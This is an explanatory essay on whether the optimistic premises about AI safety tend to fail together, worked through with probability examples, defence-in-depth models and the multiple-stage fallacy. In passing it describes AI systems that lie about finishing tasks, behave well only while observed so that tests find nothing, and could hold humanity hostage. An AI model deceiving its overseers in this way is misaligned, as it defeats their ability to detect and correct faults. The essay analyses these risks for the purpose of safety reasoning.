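# Do the Optimistic Premises About AI Safety Fail Together?

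## What does it mean to say that optimistic premises about AI fail together?

Researchers and companies who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out safe usually combine four optimistic premises: developers can solve the problem of alignment, progress is gradual, dangerous behaviour appears early, and companies and governments respond when it does. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations outside its training. To say that these premises "fail together" means that if one is false, the others are more likely to be false too.

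In one possible future, a developer trains a model slightly more capable than last year's, and during testing it lies about whether it finished a task. Engineers trace the behaviour to a flaw in the training data and correct it, and the same kind of correction works on the next model and the one after. AI takes most of a decade to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and meanwhile regulators study the incidents and write rules that companies follow. In another possible future, AI makes the same transition in a few months. Training teaches the system to behave well wherever people are checking, so the tests find nothing wrong, and the corrections that worked on weaker models no longer fix the problem. Legislators have no incident to point to until it is too late to act.

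Logically, the future could match neither picture. Alignment could be easy in a world where progress is sudden, or hard in a world with vigilant governments. People who think the premises are correlated believe such mixed worlds are less likely than they seem to someone who judges the premises one at a time. A world here means one complete way the facts and the future could be, with the same background conditions affecting every safeguard. A safeguard is anything that could prevent a catastrophe by itself, whether a technical method, an institution or a decision to stop.

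### The four premises

The case that alignment is tractable now draws on experience with commercial models. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple changes to training data made the company's models markedly better behaved over about six months of 2025. His main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third grades the result. He calls it very imperfect, and he says present work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for Anthropic staff, similarly describes most current models as pretty well aligned. It is not yet known whether that will last as the models improve.

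Gradual progress is a premise about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and gradual if it takes years. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, explains how the company's approach to safety depends on this premise. In a "discontinuous world", safety lessons come from treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. In a "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing models helps. The same release can therefore be prudent or reckless depending on a premise that nobody has yet been able to check. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post biases the company towards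 releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

A warning sign is an observable failure or test result that reveals a danger while people can still correct it. Asya Bergal and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers in 2019. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) quotes one of them, Rohin Shah, as expecting AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction. OpenAI's more recent practice relies on a similar expectation. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that, after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it paused the model's internal deployment, built new tests from the observed failures and strengthened its monitoring.

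Arguments for optimism about AI often include effective governance as a condition. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that misalignment would carry a 7% existential risk, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. Greenblatt adds that the risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try".

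| Premise | Claim | What its failure would look like | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable alignment | Developers can find methods that make AI systems pursue the intended goals, even in unfamiliar situations | Corrections that work on today's models stop working on more capable ones | Leike |
| Gradual progress | Takeoff lasts years | AI passes far beyond human level within months | OpenAI; all of Bergal's interviewees, in her judgement |
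| Early warning | Dangers show up in tests or minor incidents while people can still correct them | Systems behave well under observation, and the first unmistakable failure is a disaster | Shah, in Bergal's interviews; OpenAI |
| Effective governance | Companies and governments act on the danger in time, if need be by stopping | Companies patch the symptom and carry on; governments act late or cannot agree | Greenblatt, for the 7% figure in Transformer |

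People tend to accept or reject these premises as a set. Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, expected fast and possibly discontinuous progress and also expected companies to work around problems and redeploy. The optimists she described doubted both. This is only weak evidence that the premises tend to be true or false together, because people who talk to one another pick up one another's views and can come to share a set of opinions about claims that have no causal connection.

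### Independence and correlation

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are each late on 10% of working days. That 10% is a marginal probability, an average over all circumstances. For a premise about AI, the marginal probability is the average over all possible worlds. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, such as the probability that Ben is late given that Ana is. If Ben is late on 10% of the days when Ana is late, the same as his overall rate, the two events are independent, and both people are late on 10% × 10% = 1% of days.

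Now suppose they drive over the same bridge, and Ben is late on 60% of the days when Ana is late. Their late arrivals are now correlated, and both are late on 10% × 60% = 6% of days, six times as often as if their late arrivals were independent. Each is still late on 10% of days, so a manager who looked at one attendance record at a time would see no difference. You can't work out how often two things happen together from their marginal probabilities alone.

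Premises can also be negatively correlated, so that one is more likely to hold when another fails. This might be true of some premises about AI. For example, a sudden advance would contradict the premise that progress will be gradual, but it could also frighten governments into acting when slow progress would have left them comfortable. Whether premises fail together is therefore an empirical question, to be answered separately for each pair.

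Participants in the debate already state conditional probabilities, though they seldom call them that. Greenblatt's 7% assumes political will, and Shah told his interviewers that if takeoff is fast, "it's quite likely something goes wrong." Neither is an estimate of the overall risk, which also depends on how likely the condition is and on the risk if it fails.

### How separate arguments can share a condition

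Someone might argue for gradual AI progress from the record of past systems, and for effective governance from the way states came to regulate aircraft and medicines. Because the two arguments use different evidence and come from different experts, a reader could assign each premise a probability of 80% without noticing that they are connected. But the regulators of aircraft and medicines had years or decades to learn, so those precedents are weak evidence of what governments would do if AI progressed quickly. The reader's 80% for governance was an average over scenarios they mostly imagined as gradual, so it doesn't apply if progress is fast.

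Leike's account contains another kind of shared condition, which is people's ability to read and understand what a model produces. This ability helps them notice misbehaviour and make the training data that corrects it, so losing it would weaken both early warning and tractable alignment. He expects many current approaches to work differently once models act in ways their developers no longer understand. He also connects both premises to the speed of progress. The transition to automated research looks "pretty continuous" to him, which would let developers adapt their safeguards gradually, but he warns that automated research could speed up progress and leave little time to align systems far beyond human ability.

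Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so research should concentrate on the worlds where it fails. A fast takeoff breaks the loop because the first attempt has to succeed. The loop also fails if a system behaves well in order to deceive its overseers, because nobody sees what to fix. Wentworth gives the everyday example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. He thinks that training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to the people rating it.

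Dividing worlds by whether the trial-and-error loop works is crude, since the loop may fix one fault in a model and miss another. But the division explains how speed and concealment, though quite different, can make the same remedies fail. A hard world is one in which background conditions like these make most safeguards likely to fail, whatever the outcome.

### Layers with holes

Safety engineers commonly picture multiple safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, a comparison made by the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and its victims. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AI developers and advisers have adopted this picture under the name defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram in an update on technical safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*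 (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management, but notes that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate. OpenAI says it aims to layer defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurs. Layering helps, but how much depends on how often all the defences fail at once.

As people usually draw it, the picture assumes that the holes line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes them as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they align. But according to a patient-safety glossary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the slices in health care line up distressingly often, and more often than they would if the holes were independent. For example, a hurried technician mislabels an X-ray and a hurried surgeon fails to notice, but the same bad work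 schedule may have contributed to both mistakes. Accident analysts call this a common failure mode.

The flood at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 shows the effect in machinery. The plant had diesel generators in case it lost outside power, and batteries in case the generators failed. Engineers at the International Atomic Energy Agency report that the tsunami flooded the generators and some of the batteries, bypassing several layers of protection. Generators and batteries normally fail for unrelated reasons, but here the water could reach both, and another generator in the same place would have flooded too. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described a remedy that would have removed this shared condition, which was to move the emergency power supplies to higher ground or into watertight bunkers.

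*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) puts numbers on the two extremes. Suppose developers have ten alignment methods, each fails 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough for safety. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the methods all fail in the same cases, so the probability is 10% and nine of the methods add nothing. A single method that failed 1% of the time would then be ten times safer than all ten combined. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, although each method is equally reliable in both cases. Real safeguards fall somewhere between, and working out where requires separate calculations for worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard.

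Dung and Mai also asked how much alignment methods share weaknesses, by rating seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheapest methods, which rely on human ratings, AI ratings or training by a weaker supervisor, share almost all their weaknesses. Extreme or sudden growth in capability threatens four of the seven methods, so the tractability of alignment depends partly on progress being gradual. Two methods escape most of the technical weaknesses but have a high safety tax, meaning the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making a system safe, and they fail if nobody will accept it. One is "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain and answer questions without goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier pieces for weaker AI systems.

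The portfolio is therefore somewhat diverse, though less than its seven methods suggest. If people are unwilling to accept the tax and AI systems start to feign good behaviour early, only debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is rated as avoiding both problems, and Dung and Mai are unsure how large its tax would be. They call their ratings highly exploratory judgements, and a bad mark means only that the condition brings a non-negligible chance of failure. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance controls, which they regard as promising additions because they work so differently.

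### Correlated, false and catastrophic

Much of the disagreement about whether optimistic premises are correlated comes from confusing that claim with the claim that the premises are false or that catastrophe is likely. Suppose that tractable alignment and early warning each have a 95% probability and are perfectly correlated. If one fails, so does the other, yet both hold in 95% of worlds. An optimist can therefore accept the correlation without becoming less confident in either premise. A pessimist might give alignment and governance a 20% chance of success each and still consider them unrelated, because one depends on engineering and the other on politics. Showing that premises tend to fail together doesn't establish how likely each one is to fail, which requires separate evidence.

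All four premises could be false without a catastrophe following. The usual reasons for expecting safety would be gone, but a system with flawed goals may not pursue anything that leads to disaster, and a safeguard that works only one time in ten may happen to work. Catastrophe is also possible when all four premises are true, since the dangers OpenAI lists include deliberate misuse of AI by people, and a perfectly obedient system can serve a malicious user. Getting from correlation to a probability of disaster therefore also requires an estimate of how likely the premises are to be true and a view of how they combine. The same correlation lowers the risk if safety needs every premise and raises it if any one premise is enough.

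## When does correlation make a good outcome more likely, and when less?

Suppose that alignment has an 80% chance of being tractable and governance has an 80% chance of being effective. If the two premises are independent, both hold in 80% × 80% = 64% of worlds, and at least one holds in 96%. Now suppose that governance is still effective in 80% of worlds overall, but in 95% of those where alignment is tractable. Both premises then hold in 80% × 95% = 76% of worlds, but at least one holds in only 84%.

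A conclusion is conjunctive if it needs all of its premises, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Someone who thinks safety needs both alignment and governance should therefore be 12 percentage points more hopeful because of the correlation. Someone who thinks either would do should be 12 points less hopeful. With two premises the gain and the loss are always equal, because of a basic rule of probability:

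P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the marginal probabilities stay fixed, every point added to "both" comes off "at least one".

| Premises that hold | Independent | Governance 95% likely where alignment is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 76% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 8% |
| Neither | 4% | 16% |

The mixed worlds, where one premise holds and the other fails, shrink from 32% to 8%, and the best and worst worlds each gain 12 percentage points. If the chance that governance works rises from 80% to 95% where alignment is tractable, it has to fall to 20% where alignment is intractable for the overall probability to stay at 80%.

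### What the separate probabilities leave open

If four premises each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how they are correlated. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, each premise fails in 20. If no two premises fail in the same world, the failures take up 80 worlds, and all four premises hold in the other 20. If all four fail in the same 20 worlds, they all hold in the other 80. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. The chance that all four fail can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and is 0.16% under independence.

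The general rules are the Fréchet inequalities. The probability that all of several premises hold is at most that of the least likely premise. It is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of premises, or zero if that is negative. With four premises at 80%, the minimum is 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, or 20%. The probability that at least one premise holds is no lower than that of the most likely premise and no higher than the sum of their probabilities, up to 100%.

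If safety needs all four premises, perfect correlation cuts the probability of failure from 59% to 20%, so wrongly assuming independence overstates the risk by a factor of three. If any one premise is enough, perfect correlation raises the probability of failure from 0.16% to 20%, so the same assumption understates the risk by a factor of 125. The change in percentage points is larger in the first case, but the relative error is much larger in the second.

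Reliability engineers study the cases in between as k-out-of-n systems, which work if at least k of their n components work. Here is the calculation for four premises at 80%.

| Safety needs | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises | 41% | 80% |
| Any three | 82% | 80% |
| Any two | 97% | 80% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 80% |

If the premises are perfectly correlated, the probability of a good outcome equals the probability of a single premise, here 80%, however many premises safety needs. Perfect correlation therefore helps when the probability under independence is below 80%, and hurts when it is above. In this example, it helps if safety needs four or more premises and hurts if it needs three or fewer, so correlation can be bad news even for an optimist who thinks safety needs more than one premise.

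*Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) proves a more general version for components with identical lifetime distributions. A system's reliability equals its reliability under independence plus a series of corrections. Each correction multiplies a number describing how the components depend on each other by a weight describing how much that dependence matters to a system of that design. A strong dependence with a small weight can therefore affect reliability less than a moderate dependence with a large weight.

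Knowing only that components depend on each other doesn't generally tell us whether a system is more or less reliable than one with independent components. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) notes that this holds for an arbitrary joint distribution, whether the system needs all its components or only one. The dependence might be negative, for example. If two premises each have an 80% chance of holding and never fail together, both hold only 60% of the time, but at least one always holds.

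Checking the premises in pairs is not enough either. Suppose the premises about alignment, early warning and governance each have a 50% probability, and the governance premise holds exactly when the other two both hold or both fail. All three then hold in 25% of worlds and never fail together. If the governance premise instead holds exactly when only one of the others does, all three fail in 25% of worlds and never hold together. In both cases, any two premises are independent. The example is artificial, but Torrado finds the same kind of effect in a standard family of distributions, where dependence among four components changes a system's reliability even though the relation between every pair stays the same.

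### Premises that back each other up

Most accounts of how AI could go well are partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. Suppose that alignment, early warning and governance each have a probability of 60%, and that safety requires either alignment or both early warning and governance. Then either the developers' methods work, or they fail but people notice in time and stop. Without governance, nobody acts on the warnings. If the premises are independent, the probability of safety is 60% + 40% × 36% = 74.4%. If they are perfectly correlated, it falls to 60%, because early warning and governance fail whenever alignment does.

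Alternatively, safety might require alignment and either warnings or governance. The methods would have to work, and a frightening incident or a law would have to make companies use them. If the premises are independent, the probability of safety is 60% × 84% = 50.4%. Perfect correlation raises it to 60%, because companies then adopt the methods in every world where they work.

The three premises could also be only partly correlated. For example, warnings and governance might always succeed or fail together, perhaps because governments act whenever they see a clear warning, while alignment is independent of both.

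| What safety needs | All independent | Only warnings and governance correlated | All three correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or warnings and governance together | 74.4% | 84% | 60% |
| Alignment, and either warnings or governance | 50.4% | 36% | 60% |

In both rows, correlating two of the premises has the opposite effect from correlating all three. If warnings and governance form a backup plan, it helps if they tend to succeed together, because the plan needs both, but it hurts if they succeed mainly in worlds where alignment would have worked anyway. Whether correlation between the optimistic premises is good or bad news therefore depends on which premises are correlated and on what safety needs.

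### Soares's argument that many things must go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that survival is strongly conjunctive, meaning that many separate things need to go right for humanity to avoid ruin. He said most possible outcomes are ruinous, in response to people who thought he believed humanity would have to hit a narrow target to destroy itself. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

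Soares's requirements fall into three groups, one of which concerns the state of the world. There has to be a way to use an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, to stop anyone else from destroying the world. A leading organisation also has to know of this strategy, accept it and have time to carry it out. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that one organisation is several years ahead or that every organisation capable of building AGI is very cautious.

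Other requirements are technical. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without a real AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying one until they finish. The remaining requirements concern the organisation that builds AGI first. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, its staff have to notice dangerous warning signs, and nobody can leak the technology.

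Soares calls this a toy model and allows that some items can substitute for others, so that an excellent technical solution might make good teamwork or worldwide coordination unnecessary. He also concedes that the probabilities he multiplies are correlated, which he attributes to humanity's general incompetence. If humanity solved one of the problems, that would be evidence that it could solve the others. He concludes that survival is more likely than the product of the individual probabilities, and that however many items are added, its probability can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

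Suppose there are ten requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met. Multiplying those chances gives about 0.1%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every such requirement. Then the chance of survival is at least 5%, even if someone adds ten more requirements to the list.

Given this concession, the 90% figure depends mainly on Soares's judgement that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AI than it has been about other things. The length of his list can't support the figure, because a long list of strongly correlated requirements is not much harder to meet than a short one. A reader who thought humanity had a 40% chance of becoming that competent could accept every item on the list and still put the chance of survival at 40% or more.

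Soares also relies on positive correlation when he leaves misuse of AI out of the estimate. He says he would feel fairly optimistic about how reasonable people were if they had cleared all the other hurdles.

The list leaves out the assumption that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. If such an AI might fail, people could survive without meeting the other requirements. Soares mentions one alternative route, in which researchers learn to emulate a human brain on a computer before anyone builds AGI, but he isn't optimistic enough about such routes to lower his estimate below 90%.

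### Why people disagree about the structure

Other writers think that disaster, not safety, requires many things to happen. One is the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. In a rebuttal, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists the blogger's five ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe: people might never build superintelligent agents, ordinary training might align them, more sophisticated methods might align them, a near miss might lead people to shut them down, or AI might be unable to defeat humanity. Any one of these is enough, so disaster requires all five to fail, and the blogger gives that a probability of 2.6%.

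Other reviewers of the book also present its case as a chain. Lawfare says that the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts three explicit premises in the book and two more that the book barely argues for.

We can't choose between the two presentations by logic alone, because each can be turned into the other. If disaster requires five things to be true, safety requires only that one of them be false. Each side has described the outcome it doubts as the one with many requirements. The choice depends on whether each item really is a requirement, which in turn depends on questions about AI and politics.

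One such question is what counts as success. If the aim is to make a particular system safe, tractable alignment may be enough. If the aim is a lasting situation in which nobody builds a dangerous system, a company could still ignore good alignment methods to avoid the safety tax. Alignment would then be enough only if every developer used the methods, or if aligned systems could contain the others. Harms thinks they might not be able to, since a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon capable of killing everyone. On that view, success requires both alignment and governance, so a correlation between them makes success more likely.

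People also differ about what governance can achieve by itself. According to Harms, MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that slows AI long enough for alignment research to catch up. Such a ban would substitute for alignment if it could last indefinitely, but if it could last only a decade or two, it would make alignment more likely and safety would still require alignment in the end. How a ban enters the calculation therefore depends on how long people expect it to last.

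Gradual progress mainly affects the probabilities of the other premises, because it gives researchers time to fix faults and legislators time to act. It doesn't make a system safe by itself, so it doesn't fit neatly into either structure.

A mixed structure seems closest to the truth, and the right mixture probably depends on the period. For the first dangerous systems, a good outcome can reasonably be described as requiring either alignment or both warnings and governance, because a developer whose methods fail could still see the problem and stop. The structure becomes more conjunctive over a longer period in which many companies and countries can build such systems, because good methods have to spread and keep being used. Someone could reasonably think that correlation makes the next decade more dangerous and later decades less dangerous.

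### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six successive stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's reasoning implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

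Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) raises a more serious objection, because it doesn't depend on who won. Every candidate had to survive similar stages, so the same method would have given each of the 17 about 2%. Those chances add up to only 34%, but somebody had to win, so they should add up to 100%. The paper attributes the error mainly to dependence between the stages. Winning one stage shows that a candidate has qualities that help in the next, and it also builds momentum. Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher, adds in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that the choice of six stages was arbitrary.

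The same arithmetic applies to Silver's six stages as to the four premises. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, the probability of passing all six can be anything from 0% to 50%. Silver's 1.6% is near the bottom of that range, so any substantial positive correlation would have raised it a lot.

Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three problems behind it. The most important is that each probability should be conditional on success at every earlier stage, but even forecasters who know this tend to change their minds less when they imagine those successes than they would if they saw them happen. There may also be more than one route to the outcome, so some stages may be unnecessary. There was no contested convention in 2016, for example, because Trump had already won enough delegates. Finally, people dislike giving extreme probabilities. If they won't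 go above 80% or 90% for any stage, a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives an example. Suppose the correct probability of something is 90%, and somebody divides it into 24 claims that must all be true. Giving each claim a confident-sounding 95% and treating them as independent gives a total of about 29%. Each claim would need a probability of 99.6% for the total to be 90%. The optimist uses this against the pessimist's claim that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people won't handle all of them on the first try. She says that someone using similar reasoning would have concluded that nobody could build an AI that makes pleasing pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours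 and composition right.

None of this makes it wrong to multiply probabilities. A reply to the dialogue points out that the following equation is always true, however the events are related:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If four premises are each 80% likely, the probability of each one given those before it might be 80%, 90%, 95% and 97%. These multiply to 66%, compared with 41% if the premises were independent. The method works if the conditional probabilities are right.

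jefftk, one of the people Yudkowsky accused of the fallacy, made this defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He made each step conditional on the earlier ones, and he says he wanted the answer to be high. He also notes that businesses regularly use the method to predict what share of website visitors will buy something, and that these predictions do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But he grants that it is very hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

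A business can check its predictions against thousands of customers, but nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophe that way. It is also unclear how much success at one stage should raise confidence in the next. According to the same reply to the dialogue, if a team notices and fixes problem A, then B, then C, this is evidence that it will not prevent problem D before it happens. A team that had prevented A, B and C would deserve more confidence. Past success can therefore lower confidence in the next stage if that stage needs a different ability, such as getting something right the first time.

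Both sides in the AI debate have accused each other of the fallacy or suspected themselves of it. Bentham's Bulldog says he avoids it because he conditions on the failure of earlier safeguards. Harms answers that saying so is not enough, and that Bentham's Bulldog still relies on general uncertainty at each step when he should be imagining a specific and surprising world. Soares thought he had made the same mistake himself. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, about a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, he assigns probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises for catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he considers too low, partly because of the fallacy.

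The reverse error affects disjunctive arguments. If something could happen in many ways, a writer who slightly overestimates the probability of each can make it look almost certain. Harms gives an example that goes against his own side. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about any one year gives each a 99% chance of survival. The result is a 63% probability that AI kills everyone, almost entirely because they divided the century into years.

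Correlation makes this error worse. Ten possible causes of disaster with a 10% probability each would make disaster 65% likely if they were independent, but only 10% likely if they always occurred in the same worlds. People often call an argument "disjunctive" without stating any probabilities, which can hide this difference. In his concession about correlated requirements, Soares in effect admits that his own argument is open to this error, since each requirement that could fail is another possible cause of disaster.

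The example of the 17 candidates suggests a test for both errors. A forecaster can list what disaster requires and multiply the conditional probabilities, then separately do the same for safety. The two results should add up to 100%. If each list has six items at 50% and the forecaster treats them as independent, disaster and safety each come out at 1.6%, which leaves 97% of the probability unaccounted for. Results that add up to 100% can still be wrong, but if they don't add up, the forecaster has misjudged a conditional probability or left out a route on at least one of the lists.

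## What happens to several safeguards when some worlds are harder than others?

Forecasters who find it hard to estimate a chain of conditional probabilities can use a mixture model instead. They describe a few kinds of world, work out the probability of disaster in each, and average the results, giving more weight to the more likely kinds. The conditional probabilities can then be calculated from the model.

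Suppose there are two kinds of world. In easy worlds, each safeguard fails 10% of the time. In hard worlds, where progress might be sudden or AI systems might hide their faults, each fails 80% of the time. Hard worlds have a total probability of 20%. These numbers are only for illustration. The marginal probability that a given safeguard fails is then:

20% × 80% + 80% × 10% = 24%

The model assumes that safeguards fail independently within each kind of world. If we already know that a world is hard, the failure of one safeguard gives us no further reason to expect another to fail, because the hardness is all they share. Two safeguards therefore both fail in 80% × 80% = 64% of hard worlds and in 10% × 10% = 1% of easy worlds. The average over all worlds is:

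20% × 64% + 80% × 1% = 13.6%

Someone who knew only that each safeguard fails 24% of the time, and who treated them as independent, would get 24% × 24% = 5.8%. The general formula for n safeguards is:

P(all n fail) = h × aⁿ + (1 − h) × bⁿ

Here h is the probability of a hard world, a is each safeguard's failure rate in hard worlds, and b is its failure rate in easy ones. If the safeguards differ in quality, the product of their separate failure rates replaces each power. Each additional kind of world adds a term.

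With two safeguards, the error from assuming independence has a simple size. Call the probability that a safeguard fails in a world that world's difficulty, which is 0.8 in hard worlds and 0.1 in easy ones. Two safeguards both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared, so the overall figure is the average of the squares. The variance of a quantity, the usual measure of how spread out it is, equals the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives:

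P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is 0.24, and its square, 0.0576, is the figure for independent safeguards. Hard worlds are 0.56 above the average and easy ones 0.14 below it, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.56² + 0.8 × 0.14² = 0.0784. Adding this to 0.0576 gives 0.136, as before.

A variance is never negative and is zero only if every world is equally difficult, so two safeguards that share a difficulty fail together more often than independent ones would whenever that difficulty varies. The average failure rate doesn't affect the size of this error, so even safeguards that fail 80% of the time are independent if they fail 80% of the time in every world.

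### From two safeguards to ten

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 8.2% |
| 10 | about 6 in 10 million | 2.1% |

With four safeguards, the independence assumption makes disaster look 25 times less likely than it is in the mixture, and with ten, about 34,000 times less likely. Nearly all of the mixture's risk comes from hard worlds. With four safeguards, easy worlds contribute less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the 8.2% risk. Each further safeguard therefore removes only a fifth of the remaining risk, compared with about three quarters under independence.

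Suppose there is a 20% chance that we live in a hard world, where every safeguard fails, and that in other worlds each safeguard fails independently 10% of the time. The chance that four safeguards all fail is then 20.01%, and adding more cannot bring it below 20%. A developer who tested each safeguard separately could find that it fails 28% of the time, treat the failures as independent, and calculate a risk of 0.6% for four together.

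These figures hold only if any one working safeguard prevents disaster. If safety instead needed all four to work, the correlation would make safety more likely, as it does when safety needs all four premises. All four work in 0.9⁴ = 66% of easy worlds and in almost no hard ones, so they all work 53% of the time overall, compared with 0.76⁴ = 33% if they were independent.

### Learning from a failure

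Suppose that 20 of 100 equally likely worlds are hard and 80 are easy. The first safeguard fails in 16 of the hard worlds and 8 of the easy ones. If we know only that it failed, we are in one of those 24 worlds, 16 of which are hard, so the probability that our world is hard rises from 20% to 67%.

The second safeguard fails in 80% of those 16 hard worlds and 10% of the 8 easy ones. That leaves 12.8 hard worlds and 0.8 easy ones, so the probability of a hard world is now 94%.

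| Safeguards that have failed so far | Probability of a hard world | Probability that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| One | 67% | 57% |
| Two | 94% | 76% |
| Three | 99% | 79% |

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in the last column gives 24% × 57% × 76% × 79% = 8.2%, the same as the mixture formula. The conditional probability rises most after the first failure, from 24% to 57%. Someone who allowed for correlation by raising the probability of each later failure from 24% to only 30%, for example, would put the risk with four safeguards at 0.65%, which is far too low.

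Failure is eight times as common in hard worlds as in easy ones, so each failure multiplies the odds of a hard world by eight. The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 2 to 1 after one failure, 16 to 1 after two and 128 to 1 after three. If the first safeguard works instead, the probability of a hard world falls from 20% to about 5%, provided that people can tell it really worked.

Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own (*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, 1996). If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. At worst, any conditions that stopped one pump would also stop the other, and the second pump would add no protection.

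Littlewood also proves a mirror image of this result, that a repaired pump that has failed in one environment is more likely to fail in another, because it is probably a weak pump. A failure can therefore be evidence about the safeguard or about the world, and the figures in the table are based on the assumption that it is evidence only about the world. Suppose a badly designed safeguard fails 80% of the time in every world. When it fails, we learn nothing about which kind of world we are in, so the probability of a hard world stays at 20%. The table applies only to safeguards that usually work in easy worlds.

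### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, five mediocre programs could together form an excellent system.

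*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines a function that gives, for each input, the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. Here, an input corresponds to a world and a program to a safeguard. The paper proves that independently chosen programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur, and that the variance of the proportion across inputs measures the departure from independence. Even programs that rarely fail may not fail independently, because they may all fail on the same few inputs.

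They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin comes up tails 50% of the time. Although neither coin affects the other, both come up tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

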